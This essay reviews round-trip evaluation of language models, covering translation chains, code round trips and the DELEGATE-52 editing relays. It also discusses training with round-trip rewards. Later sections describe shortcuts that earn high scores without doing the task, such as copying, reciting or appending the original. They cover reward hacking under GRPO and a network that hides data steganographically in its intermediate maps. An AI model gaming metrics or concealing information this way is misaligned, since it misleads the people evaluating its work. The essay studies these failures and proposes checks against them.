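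They also tested whether models could correct themselves. In each round, the model criticised its answer, decided whether to keep it, and rewrote it if necessary. The first round helped, especially on the tasks that required inverting the code, but the second added little. Maveli and colleagues conclude that self-criticism can fix formatting and shallow mistakes but not a misunderstanding of the algorithm. Two rounds on a subset of the arithmetic coding tasks are weak evidence for a general limit. The procedure also favoured the models, because it stopped as soon as an answer matched the correct one, before a later round could spoil it. A user who doesn't know the correct answer wouldn't know when to stop.

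Training QwQ-32B on step-by-step records of the algorithms running helped more. Its score for compressing with the encoder rose to 80.0% for run-length encoding and 87.5% for LZW. Decompression with arithmetic coding reached only 30.8%, and Huffman compression stayed at 0%.

### When the returned program is better

All of these tests treat a change in behaviour as a failure. Vallecillos Ruiz, Grishina and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Latent Automated Program Repair Capabilities of Large Language Models*, instead use round trips to try to fix bugs. They have a model translate a faulty Java function into English or another programming language and then back, without telling it about the bug. The idea is that bugs are less common than the correct versions of the same code, so a model that tends to write typical code may remove them.

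In one example, StarCoderBase received a faulty function named `largest_prime_factor`. It described the function as returning "the largest prime factor of the number passed in," which was what the programmer had intended but not what the code did. The model then wrote a working version from that description and the function's name, so the error in the description led to the repair.

With English as the intermediate language, GPT-4 produced code that passed all the tests for 100 of the 164 bugs in HumanEval-Java, a set of problems with deliberately planted faults. Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues checked the code by hand and found a correct fix for 97 of the bugs. Each bug got ten attempts and only one had to succeed, so a single round trip doesn't necessarily repair most bugs. GPT-4 did much worse on real projects, fixing 17 of 130 bugs in one set and 7 of 89 in another. Across all the benchmarks,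 round trips fixed 46 bugs that models trained specifically for program repair had missed.

GPT-3.5 fixed 84 of the HumanEval-Java bugs at the most random setting, compared with 39 at the least random. Although a tester who wants a stable measurement would normally reduce randomness, it helps with repair because it makes the ten attempts more varied.

Round trips through another programming language fixed at most 5 of the 164 bugs. Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues think that languages such as Java and C# are so similar that the model copies the bug along with the rest of the code. This is plausible, but they tested only small, older models this way. Two of these models fixed only 3 and 4 bugs through English, compared with 0 and 1 through C#. Much of GPT-4's advantage must therefore come from the model rather than the intermediate language.

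A comparison with the original program can therefore have four outcomes:

| | Returned program behaves the same | Returned program behaves differently |
|---|---|---|
| Original is correct | Success | New bug |
| Original has a bug | Bug preserved | Bug repaired, or a different bug |

Most changes are not improvements, and the great majority of the failed repairs passed fewer than 10% of the tests, so a difference between the two programs is still usually a bad sign. But if the original might be wrong, a tester can't tell a repair from a new fault just by checking whether they agree.

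This matters less for Allamanis and colleagues' project study, where every original passes its project's tests, than for IdentityChain and the tree test, which can start from a wrong program. On either of those two, a model that fixed the bug would score lower than one that kept it. Testers can avoid this by first running independent tests on the originals, then either leaving out the programs that fail or scoring them separately.

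## What happens to content over long chains?

The tests described so far use short chains, with three round trips in the tree test and five in IdentityChain, but a working document may go through dozens of changes. Longer chains show whether the losses keep growing or level off.

### A hundred round trips

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, put short English texts through 100 round trips each and compared every English version with the original. Llama-3.1-8B translated one news story into Thai and back, about a lorry driver fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a £50,000 car. In the English version after ten round trips, a bus was fined $50,000. After 50, the bus received $50,000 in compensation and there had been an explosion. After 100, a small car received the compensation.

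The study has three designs. In the simplest, one model translates between English and a single other language throughout. Another assigns each translation at random to either Llama or the similarly sized Mistral-7B. The most complex sends the text through two or four languages in random order before returning it to English, and divides the translations among two or three models.

Mohamed and colleagues measured accuracy with FActScore, which splits a text into individual facts and calculates the share that a trusted source supports. They used the original text as the source and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check the facts. A text that had shrunk to one true sentence would still get a perfect score, so they also used measures of word overlap.

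The table shows the average slope of the accuracy score for news stories in the simplest design. A more negative slope means the score falls faster.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| French | −0.004 | −0.007 |
| German | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Dutch | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Vietnamese | −0.008 | −0.027 |
| Chinese | −0.011 | −0.024 |
| Thai | −0.018 | −0.038 |

These figures can't be the average loss per round trip over the whole chain, because 100 losses of 0.038 would add up to 3.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. They are still useful for comparing languages.

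Mohamed and colleagues suggest that some languages did worse because the models had seen less text in them. This fits the results better than their other suggestion, that French, German and Dutch benefit from sharing the Latin alphabet with English. Vietnamese also uses the Latin alphabet, but it did worse than all three, and with Mistral it did worse than Chinese on all three kinds of text in the study. *M-GATE* later found a similar link between translation scores and the amount of text on the web.

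Mixing the two models did not help much. Through French, the mixed chain had a slope of −0.007, the same as Mistral alone. Through Thai, its slope was −0.035, only slightly better than Mistral alone and much worse than Llama alone. The mixed chain did about as badly as its weaker member, even though Llama did about half the translations. This makes sense, because even a good translator can't restore a fact that an earlier translation lost.

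In the most complex design, nearly all the distortion happened in the first ten iterations. With French, Thai and two models, the original supported only 6.3% of the facts after ten iterations and 4% after 100. Adding Chinese and German lowered the ten-iteration figure to 5.4%. Mohamed and colleagues conclude that more languages speed up the distortion, but the text also went through more translations, five per iteration instead of three.

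### Lower temperature and stricter prompts

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Mohamed and colleagues tested five temperatures by having Llama translate 30 news stories into French and back repeatedly. At temperatures near zero, accuracy dropped slightly over the first two round trips and then stayed about level. At 1.0, the highest temperature tested, it kept falling.

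In one story, UEFA, European football's governing body, fined the English and Irish associations because fans had booed the national anthems. At the lowest temperature, this account survived 100 round trips. At 0.75, the anthems themselves had become offensive, and at 1.0 the booing had become unspecified "incidents".

The levelling off probably happens because, with almost no randomness, a text that comes back unchanged once will keep coming back unchanged. An IdentityChain test can stop early for the same reason. Mohamed and colleagues' result suggests that degradation can stop after a few steps, although they call it inevitable.

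A stricter prompt, which told the model not to add, omit or change any details, also preserved more content than a one-line request to translate. Both experiments used a single small model from 2024, so the gains may differ for current models. Texts also drifted when the models repeatedly rephrased them in English, so the problem isn't limited to translation.

### Twenty edits to a working document

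A translation chain repeats much the same operation, but people ask for many different changes to a document. Laban and colleagues built DELEGATE-52 to simulate this more varied work. Their test is a relay, which applies different round trips to the same document one after another.

The benchmark has 310 work environments in 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and usually 5 to 10 reversible editing tasks. For example, a model may have to split the accounting ledger and merge it again, or convert its amounts to euros and back. To come up with realistic tasks, the researchers imagined what people such as an auditor or a grant writer would want from the document.

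Many useful edits cannot be reversed from the edited text alone. If a model sorts the sections of a report by topic, the result does not show their original order. Laban and colleagues often solve this by asking the model to record the old order in a separate file. The instructions never mention that the model will later have to undo the edit.

A relay has ten round trips. Laban and colleagues count each leg as one interaction, so there are 20 interactions in total. Most environments have fewer than ten tasks, so some tasks come up again later in the relay. The score after k interactions is

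RS@k(s) = sim(s, ŝ_(k/2))

where s is the original document and ŝ_(k/2) is the version after k/2 round trips. Laban and colleagues compare every version with the original, which avoids the distortions of the tree test's shorter paths.

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. The table shows scores out of 100 for ten of them. The last column shows the score each model would have after 20 interactions if every round trip removed the same proportion as the first.

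| Model | After 2 | After 10 | After 20 | Constant-loss prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.6 |
| GPT 5.2 | 92.7 | 74.4 | 66.1 | 46.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39.4 |
| GPT 4.1 | 88.9 | 62.2 | 49.5 | 30.8 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0 | 47.5 | 35.8 | 6.4 |
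| Mistral Large 3 | 82.4 | 46.1 | 35.5 | 14.4 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 0.0 |

The best three models lost an average of 25 points, and all 19 lost an average of 50. Laban and colleagues describe the 25 points as 25% of the document's content, but this is loose because the score is a weighted measure of similarity, with weights that vary by field.

The results also vary a lot by field. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98 after 20 interactions. In Python programming, 17 of the 19 models were ready, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, was ready in only 11 of the 52 fields. In single round trips, GPT 5.2 scored slightly higher on repetitive, structured documents and slightly lower on ordinary prose.

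### Why the losses slow down

If every round trip preserved the same share of what was left, the score after n trips would be

S_n = (S_1)^n

GPT 5.4 scored 94.3 after one trip, so this formula predicts a score of 100 × 0.943^10, or about 56, after ten. It scored 71.5. All 19 models scored higher than the formula predicted. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7% of its score on the first trip, but only 0.8% of its remaining score on the tenth.

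Part of this comes from averaging over easy and hard documents. Suppose a model never damages half the documents and removes 11.4% of the remaining content from the other half on each trip. Its average after one trip is 94.3, the same as GPT 5.4's. After ten trips, the easy documents still score 100 and the hard ones have fallen to about 30, so the average is 65, compared with 56 if every document lost 5.7% per trip. The average falls more slowly over time because the documents the model damages have less left to lose, not because the model has improved.

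Models also lose less content when a chain repeats the same task. In a side experiment, Laban and colleagues used one task for all ten round trips. GPT 5.4 finished with a score of 87.1, compared with 66.9 on the same set of environments when the tasks varied. For the other three models tested, the gap was between 18 and 23 points. A task that tends to remove a particular detail can remove it only once, while a new task may damage something else. Since the main relays start repeating tasks after 5 to 10 round trips, their later losses are probably smaller than they would be with new tasks each time, as Laban and colleagues also predict.

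A longer version of the relay repeated the existing tasks to reach 100 interactions for four models. GPT 5.4's score fell from 72.9 after 20 interactions to 58.7 after 100, and GPT 4.1's fell from 49.3 to 33.3. Both scores kept falling after the first 20 interactions, but more slowly.

Assuming a constant loss per step can also be too optimistic. *NetlistBench* (2026) tests how well models edit text descriptions of electronic circuits, with 3 to 15 interdependent edits in a single instruction. These edits are not round trips, but errors accumulate in a similar way. Claude's accuracy was 80% with 3 edits and 26% with 15. If each group of three edits had the same chance of success, accuracy with 15 would be 0.80^5, or 33%. The same calculation predicts 17% for Gemini, which scored 6%, and 18% for GPT-4.1, which scored 34%. A short test therefore gives only a rough estimate of performance on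 a long one, and the estimate can be too high or too low.

### A few large failures

Average scores fall smoothly, but the scores of individual documents usually don't. Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a drop of at least 10 points in a single round trip, and write that these failures account for about 80% of the total loss. Their table shows 81% for GPT 5.4 and higher figures for every other model, up to 97% for GPT 5 Nano.

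In the published averages, drops of less than 10 points add up to between 3 and 8 points for each model over a whole relay. The larger drops, called critical failures, add up to 19 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 94 for GPT 5 Nano. Weak models have fewer points left to lose in small drops, but the strong models' advantage clearly comes from having fewer critical failures rather than fewer small mistakes.

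Gemini 3.1 Pro had a critical failure on the first round trip in only 6.5% of relays, but 38.1% of relays had one by the end. Of the documents that got through the first trip without such a failure, about a third had one later. A user who checked the first few edits carefully and then stopped would often miss the edit that caused the failure.

Stronger models also make a different kind of error. To separate missing content from wrong content, Laban and colleagues counted elements such as ledger entries or recipe ingredients:

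coverage = min(n_gen / n_ref, 1)

deletion = 1 − coverage

corruption = coverage − s

Here n_ref is the number of elements in the original, n_gen is the number in the returned document, and s is the similarity score. If a ledger had 100 entries and the returned version had 90 and scored 0.75, deletion would account for 0.10 of the loss and corruption for 0.15.

On this measure, deletion accounts for 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but 22% to 27% for the two Claude 4.6 models. The stronger models' errors may be harder to find, because a wrong amount in a complete ledger looks normal, while a missing section makes a document visibly shorter.

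These numbers may overstate the contrast, because a model that dropped ten entries and invented ten others would have full coverage, and all of its errors would count as corruption. Laban and colleagues also labelled individual failures by type, and deletion made up 28% of failures for Claude Opus 4.6 and 43% for GPT 4o, a much narrower range.

### What one round trip can't predict

GPT 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip, at 91.5 and 91.1. After ten round trips, GPT 5 had fallen to 48.3 and Kimi K2.5 to 64.1.

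A model's average score after one round trip measures how much content has been lost, but doesn't show whether later trips will cause more loss. For example, one model might ruin one document in ten on the first trip, leaving each with a score of 10 out of 100, and then make no more mistakes. Another might have a one-in-ten chance of ruining each document on every trip, with each failure removing 90% of the document's remaining score. Both models average 91 after one trip, but after ten, the first still averages 91 and the second averages 39.

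GPT 5 behaved more like the second model. On the first trip, it had critical failures in 14.9% of relays, fewer than Kimi's 18.5%. Among relays with no earlier critical failure, GPT 5 failed in about 17% on the second trip and 18% on the third, while Kimi failed in 9% and 10%. By the end, 71.5% of GPT 5's relays had had a critical failure, compared with 61.3% of Kimi's.

Kimi also regained more points than GPT 5. GPT 5's drops added up to an average of 54.9 points per relay, but its final score was only 51.7 points below 100, so its score must have risen by about 3 points on later trips. The same calculation gives about 7 points for Kimi. Some of these gains could come from a later edit fixing a formatting error that had stopped the parser from reading part of the document. The difference in recovery accounts for nearly 4 points of the final 16-point gap, and GPT 5's larger losses account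 for the rest.

Models rank almost the same after two interactions as after 20, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across all 19 models. Laban and colleagues write in their introduction that the score after two interactions does not predict the score after 20, which is wrong for ranking models. The longer relay is still valuable because it shows how large the eventual loss is and separates models that look the same at first. GPT 5, Kimi K2.5, GPT 5.1 and Grok 4 were within one point of each other after one round trip but spread across 16 points after ten.

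### Longer documents and irrelevant files

To test the effect of document length, Laban and colleagues made documents of six sizes in five fields and gave them to GPT 5.4. For documents of about 1,000 tokens, the score fell from 97.3 after 2 interactions to 91.4 after 20. For documents of about 10,000 tokens, it fell from 90.1 to 59.9.

The gap between the shortest and longest documents grew from 7 points to about 32. A constant proportional loss would have widened it even more, to 41 points, so ordinary accumulation is enough to explain the widening, although Laban and colleagues say that length and the number of interactions multiply each other's effects. They tested only five documents of each size, and the results are noisy. After 2 interactions, the 6,000-token documents scored higher than the 1,000-token ones.

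In the main experiment, the model also received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of distractors, documents on related subjects that it didn't need for the task. Removing them made little difference at first but more by the end. Without them, GPT 5.4 scored 0.4 points higher after 2 interactions and 6.3 points higher after 20. Across the four models tested, the final gains ranged from 2.8 to 8.4 points. The paper describes the benefit as consistent across all models and rounds, but GPT 4.1 did slightly better with the distractors on three of the first four round trips.

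### Do tools help?

In the main experiment, a model had to write out the whole edited document. People normally change only the parts that need changing, as do many AI coding tools. Laban and colleagues therefore gave four models a harness, software that let them read, write and delete files and run Python code. All four did worse with the harness. The table compares their scores after 20 interactions.

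| Model | Share of edits made with code | Without tools | With tools | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 71.5 | 68.3 | −3.2 |
| GPT 5.2 | 39% | 66.1 | 63.4 | −2.7 |
| GPT 5.1 | 15% | 60.5 | 52.1 | −8.4 |
| GPT 4.1 | 10% | 49.5 | 40.4 | −9.1 |

The result is surprising because the harness also let models skip the distractors, which they otherwise had to read. Laban and colleagues think the extra text from tool use was part of the problem, since the models processed two to five times as many tokens. They also chose tasks that a short program couldn't complete alone.

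The programmer Simon Willison criticised this experiment on Hacker News. He argued that reading a file and writing it out again is "just round-tripping with an extra step", and that a proper harness needs commands for replacing or inserting a piece of text. He acknowledged that the models could have written Python code to do this. The two models that used code most lost the least from having tools, which fits his criticism, but they were also the strongest of the four.

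Another developer replied that replacing pieces of text may be no more accurate than rewriting the whole file. Targeted commands would also be of limited use for some of the tasks. Correcting one date in a ledger is a small replacement, but splitting the ledger into a file for each category means moving every entry. A command that moves text without the model retyping it might help more, and another commenter asked for one.

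This basic harness didn't solve the problem, but the experiment doesn't rule out that other tools could. Laban and colleagues say the harness was not an optimised system.

### How far the results apply to ordinary work

Half of the interactions in a relay undo the previous edit. Someone who asks for a ledger in euros usually wants to keep it in euros, and has no reason to ask for the entries to be put back in their original order. Some of the measured damage therefore comes from requests that few users would make. But real projects can involve longer documents and more varied tasks than the relays, and both increased the losses.

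Undoing edits is an even bigger problem in the small image test that accompanies the main study. Nine image models edited six photographs, and none scored above 64 after one round trip or above 31 after ten. One edit replaces chicken with salmon, and the model then has to change it back. A model that sees only the salmon can't know what the original chicken looked like, so even a perfect editor would lose points. The image scores therefore aren't directly comparable with the text scores, although Laban and colleagues compare them.

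The study also has no human oversight between interactions, while a real user might notice a missing page and ask for it back. Commenters on Hacker News pointed out that the study has no human baseline either. They disagreed about whether people would damage less of a document in the same 20 steps, which nobody has measured.

The researchers responded to the wider discussion in May 2026 with Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and diagnostic tool, not a measure of a model's overall ability or of whether users get what they want. They also say that commercial systems can reduce the damage by checking results and using tools made for particular kinds of documents. This is plausible, but they give no figures for how much such systems help.

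DELEGATE-52 scores after 20 interactions rose from 14.7 for the November 2024 version of GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4, released 16 months later. No scores seem to be available for models released since April 2026, so the published results probably understate what the best current models can do.

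## Can a model score well without doing the task?

A program that returned every document unchanged would score 100 on DELEGATE-52, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.9. The program would never have split a ledger or converted an amount, but its final document would match the original perfectly. A round-trip score is only meaningful if the model tried to follow the forward instruction, and the score alone can't show whether it did.

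### Four shortcuts

A model can get a perfect score without doing the task in at least four ways.

| Shortcut | Forward instruction | Intermediate | Backward leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the input unchanged | Translate the committee sentence into French | The same English sentence | Returns it again |
| Recite the input | Describe the function `product` in English | "A function that reads: `def product(a, b): return a * b`" | Copies out the code |
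| Append the original | Convert a ledger to euros | A careless euro version, with the dollar ledger underneath | Deletes the euro version |
| Recall a famous text | Translate the Gettysburg Address into Hausa | A few garbled sentences about a nation and a battlefield | Writes out the speech from memory |

These shortcuts all work because the formula doesn't score the intermediate. Any two steps that cancel out score 1, whether the forward leg translates into French, changes nothing or spells every word backwards. A model that copies, recites or appends puts the whole original into the intermediate, so the backward leg only has to extract it. If the text is famous, the intermediate only has to identify it.

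Running the legs in separate sessions keeps the original out of the conversation, but it doesn't block any of these, because the original can still reach the model through the intermediate or the training data.

A model can take a shortcut without intending to cheat. One that handles Guarani poorly may leave a difficult sentence in English. The tree test's programming task has the same weakness, because a model that changes nothing, or only renames a variable, gets full marks on every path.

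### Did models take shortcuts in DELEGATE-52?

Laban and colleagues guard against shortcuts partly through their choice of documents and edits. They avoided very famous documents, which a model might have memorised, and preferred recent ones. They also left out edits that only add text. An edit may add a section to a report if it also changes the existing text, for example by reordering it, so that deleting the new section is not enough to restore the original.

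These rules control what the instructions ask for, but a model could still reorder the report and leave the old version below the new one. In the experiment with tools, the software also prevents a model from finishing until it has written a file or run some Python code, but the model could meet this requirement by saving the same text again.

To find out what models did at each step, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 classify a sample of individual steps from the main experiment. It read the instruction and the document before and after the edit, then chose one of eight labels: fully executed, partially executed, cut short, unrelated output, cosmetic changes only, returned unchanged, empty, or impossible because earlier errors had removed the necessary material. An attempt with mistakes still counted as executed. The 12,409 judgements covered all 19 models and five score ranges.

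| Label | Share of steps |
|---|---|
| Fully executed | 77.1% |
| Partially executed | 16.7% |
| Returned unchanged, empty or unrelated | 3.0% |
| Cut short, cosmetic or impossible | 3.2% |

Outright copying was therefore rare. Partial work was much more common, and it can also raise a score. A model told to sort a ledger by category and convert it to euros might only sort it, which leaves less to undo. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may slightly overstate the models' ability for this reason.

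A shortcut produces a high score, so the highest-scoring round trips are the ones to worry about. Models did only part of the task in 9.5% of the steps from round trips that scored 98 or more, though it is reassuring that compliance rises with the score. The paper instead treats the lowest-scoring round trips as the critical test. Models attempted the instruction in 82.3% of the steps from round trips that scored below 20, so most of the low scores came from mistakes rather than from ignoring the instruction.

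Because Laban and colleagues sampled by score range, the overall percentages may not hold for the whole experiment. GPT 5.4, which produced the labels, is also one of the 19 models tested, and the appendix doesn't compare its labels with a person's.

### The assumptions behind the score

Another appendix lists the assumptions that must hold for the scores to be meaningful. One is that the forward leg changes the document, or f(s) ≠ s. A model could satisfy this by moving a comma, so the compliance check is much stricter.

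A more doubtful assumption is that errors in the forward leg survive the backward leg. This requires that different intermediates lead to different reconstructions, and that the backward leg almost never makes a mistake that exactly cancels an earlier one. Laban and colleagues argue that language models are random enough not to cancel their own errors systematically. But a model with some randomness can still mask errors if it is strongly biased towards typical wording, because it can keep turning a mistaken "should" back into the expected "must".

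Laban and colleagues also report that low scores consistently reflected real damage when they inspected the documents by hand. This is good evidence that the test raises few false alarms, but checking low scores can't show how often errors are masked, because masked errors produce high scores.

A forward edit can be poor or trivial and still be easy to reverse, so Laban and colleagues say in their appendix that the score measures how well content survives a cycle of edits, not the quality of any single edit. They also had to leave out open-ended requests, such as making a recipe more appealing, because no instruction could specify a unique way to reverse them.

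### Controls that look at the intermediate

The most direct remedy is to check the intermediate before giving any credit:

score = check(y) × sim(x, x̂)

Here check(y) is 1 if the intermediate has the requested form and 0 otherwise. For translation, a language-identification program can check this even if the tester can't read the language. For a ledger split by category, a script can confirm that there are several files and that no single file holds every entry.

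A text can be mostly French and still have the English original at the end, so the tester should also search the intermediate output for long copied passages. How much copying is acceptable depends on the task. A correctly split ledger keeps every entry word for word, but a French translation should not contain a full English paragraph.

A length limit makes recitation harder, but under the 128-character limit that Allamanis and colleagues set, a model could still have recited their shortest code samples in full. Forward lift wouldn't detect this, because the original code is the most useful description a model could give.

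To control for memory, the tester can replace the intermediate with just a title or an opening line, and discard any text that the model can still restore. The tester can also alter a detail before the test begins. If the tester changes the opening of the Gettysburg Address to "Four score and nine years ago" and the model returns "Four score and seven", it probably relied on memory.

Automatic checks only catch shortcuts that someone thought of, so a person should also read some of the intermediates. If a share p of the intermediates contain a shortcut, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. An auditor who finds no shortcuts in 100 randomly chosen intermediates can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 3%. The highest-scoring round trips are worth auditing separately, since successful shortcuts end up among them.

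Finally, the tester can confirm that the checks work by including a dummy model that returns whatever it receives. It gets 100 under the bare formula and should get 0 once the checks are in place. A second dummy that appends the original to filler text would test the search for copied passages.

### When the score becomes a training target

Developers train today's models to follow instructions, and an occasional round-trip test doesn't teach them shortcuts. They could learn shortcuts if developers used the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model tries several answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Allamanis and colleagues warn that a model trained on their formula could naturally learn to recite its input and then copy it back. Researchers call this kind of shortcut reward hacking.

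A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), shows how it could happen. GRPO compares each answer's reward, R_i, with the rewards of the other answers to the same prompt:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

Training makes answers with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative A_i less likely. Suppose three real translations get round-trip scores of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, while a fourth answer, the untranslated English, gets 1.00. Their values of A_i are −0.99, −0.55, −0.11 and +1.65. The model therefore learns to copy the English rather than produce any of the three translations, even if it made that first copy only by chance.

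Laban and colleagues suggest that developers could use DELEGATE-52 for training, but they warn that models might learn to leave documents unedited or to store copies of the original in them. They recommend rewarding a model for following the instruction as well as preserving the content.

### The photograph hidden in the map

Checking that an intermediate looks right may not be enough after training. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, studied an image system that learned to turn aerial photographs into maps and back. They trained it on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. One part of the training pushed the outputs to look like real maps and photographs, and another part penalised round trips that failed to return the original:

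loss = ‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

Here F turns a photograph x into a map, and G turns a map y into a photograph.

The reconstructed photographs were suspiciously good. In one, a white roof had the same pattern of black dots as the original, although the map in between showed the roof as solid grey. Many different photographs correspond to the same map, so the visible map could not have supplied this detail. The network had learned to encode it in the map as tiny colour variations that people can barely see.

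Chu and colleagues confirmed this by damaging the maps slightly. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 changed the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did, and compressing the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise had little effect, which suggests that most of the information was in the fine variations and not in the visible map. They could also make almost any map produce a photograph of their choice by adding a faint signal to it.

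A tester can look for hidden information in text with a similar experiment, in which another model paraphrases the French before it is translated back. The paraphrase should preserve the meaning. The score would probably fall a little even without hidden information, but a large drop would suggest that the exact wording carried information beyond the meaning.

Chu and colleagues suggested that adding an extra channel to the map could fix this by giving the network a legitimate place to store the missing detail. DELEGATE-52 does much the same when it has a model record the old order of a report's sections in a separate file.

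### Training translators on round trips

*Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (Attia and Fikri, 2026) shows that round-trip rewards can improve translation. Attia and Fikri trained two of Meta's NLLB translation models, with 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Each model translated English sentences into another language and back. The reward was the similarity of the returned English to the original, measured with chrF++, which counts shared sequences of characters and words.

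The table shows chrF++ scores for the forward translations, compared with human ones.

| Language | 600M, before | 600M, after | 1.3B, before | 1.3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Aymara | 24.4 | 28.1 | 26.0 | 28.7 |
| Wolof | 20.7 | 24.0 | 24.7 | 26.7 |
| Russian | 48.8 | 52.8 | 50.1 | 55.2 |
| Friulian | 45.8 | 47.6 | 49.4 | 50.8 |
| Dyula | 18.0 | 22.5 | 18.2 | 23.0 |
| Bhojpuri | 43.1 | 44.0 | 44.3 | 44.8 |

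The average gain was 3.0 points for the smaller model and 2.7 for the larger one. (The paper prints higher averages for the untrained models, but they don't match the scores for the individual languages.) These scores compare the translations with human ones, so a model that had learned to copy the English would not have gained. An older method, which trains on machine-translated sentence pairs, did about as well. It requires text in the target language, though, while Attia and Fikri used only English.

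As safeguards, they penalised the model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself and monitored the outputs for copying and repetition. They updated the reference copy every 16 steps, so the penalty probably limited how fast the model changed more than how far. They also had separate language models rate how natural the translations were, and these ratings improved for every language except Bhojpuri.

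The training did go wrong when they replaced chrF++ with BLEURT, a neural network that predicts human ratings. In a run on Central Aymara, the returned English scored high on BLEURT while the quality of the Aymara collapsed. A measure that recognises paraphrases may be better for testing but worse for training, because training rewards outputs that the measure overrates. Selecting outputs by score has a similar effect. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes TRANS-ZERO, a translation system that searches for the candidate with the best round-trip score, also measured with BLEURT.

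Errors remained even after successful training. In one English source sentence, the writer keeps dog treats on hand. The trained model's Friulian translation came back into English as having "the dogs' bells in my hand".

*Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) used a different kind of reward, a MetricX score that compared each translation directly with its source. In some language directions, the models learned to copy the source sentence. MetricX subtracts up to 25 points for errors, but when the task was to translate into Chinese, it subtracted only 2.36 points for a Korean translation and 3.08 for an English paraphrase.

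Liu and colleagues therefore gave any output in the wrong language the minimum reward. They also rewarded translations whose words matched those of the source one for one, to discourage omissions and additions. But copied words match perfectly, so this reward could encourage translations that mixed languages, which their language detector often missed. They therefore added a program to find and mask the copied parts. With all these safeguards, one model's average score rose from 57.3 to 67.0 across more than 1,400 language directions, as judged by Gemini 3 Flash, which had played no part in the training.

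A language check alone can make a large difference. In *MO-GRPO* (2025), a model trained with GRPO to translate into Chinese produced outputs that were not in Chinese 68.7% of the time. A heavy penalty for using the wrong language cut this to 1.2%.

Another approach is to ask the model to restore only part of the input. *DuPO* (She, Bao and colleagues, 2026) hides one part and has the model recover it from its answer and the remaining parts. For example, if a problem asks how many pencils are in 3 boxes of 4, the model has to recover the 4 from its answer, 12, and the number of boxes. The model has little room to copy the question into a short numerical answer. She et al. report average gains of 2.1 COMET points across 756 translation directions and 6.4 points across four mathematics benchmarks.

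Using a separate backward model makes it harder for the two legs to develop a private code. *MAS-Bai* (2026), a translation system for Bai, a language of south-west China, uses round trips to find drafts that need more work. Its BLEU score was 12.9 without this stage and 16.2 with it. When the backward model learned from different examples than the rest of the system, the score was still 15.9, so most of the gain didn't depend on shared data. Two bilingual researchers' ratings of 150 drafts had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the round-trip scores.

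For code, *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* uses round trips to select training examples, not as a reward. A model describes a circuit design, and another step rebuilds the design from the description. This selection process left about 3,100 examples for reinforcement learning. Filtering is safer because the model that writes the descriptions isn't trained to raise the score. But a description that repeated the code would still pass the filter, and the resulting exercise would contain its own answer.
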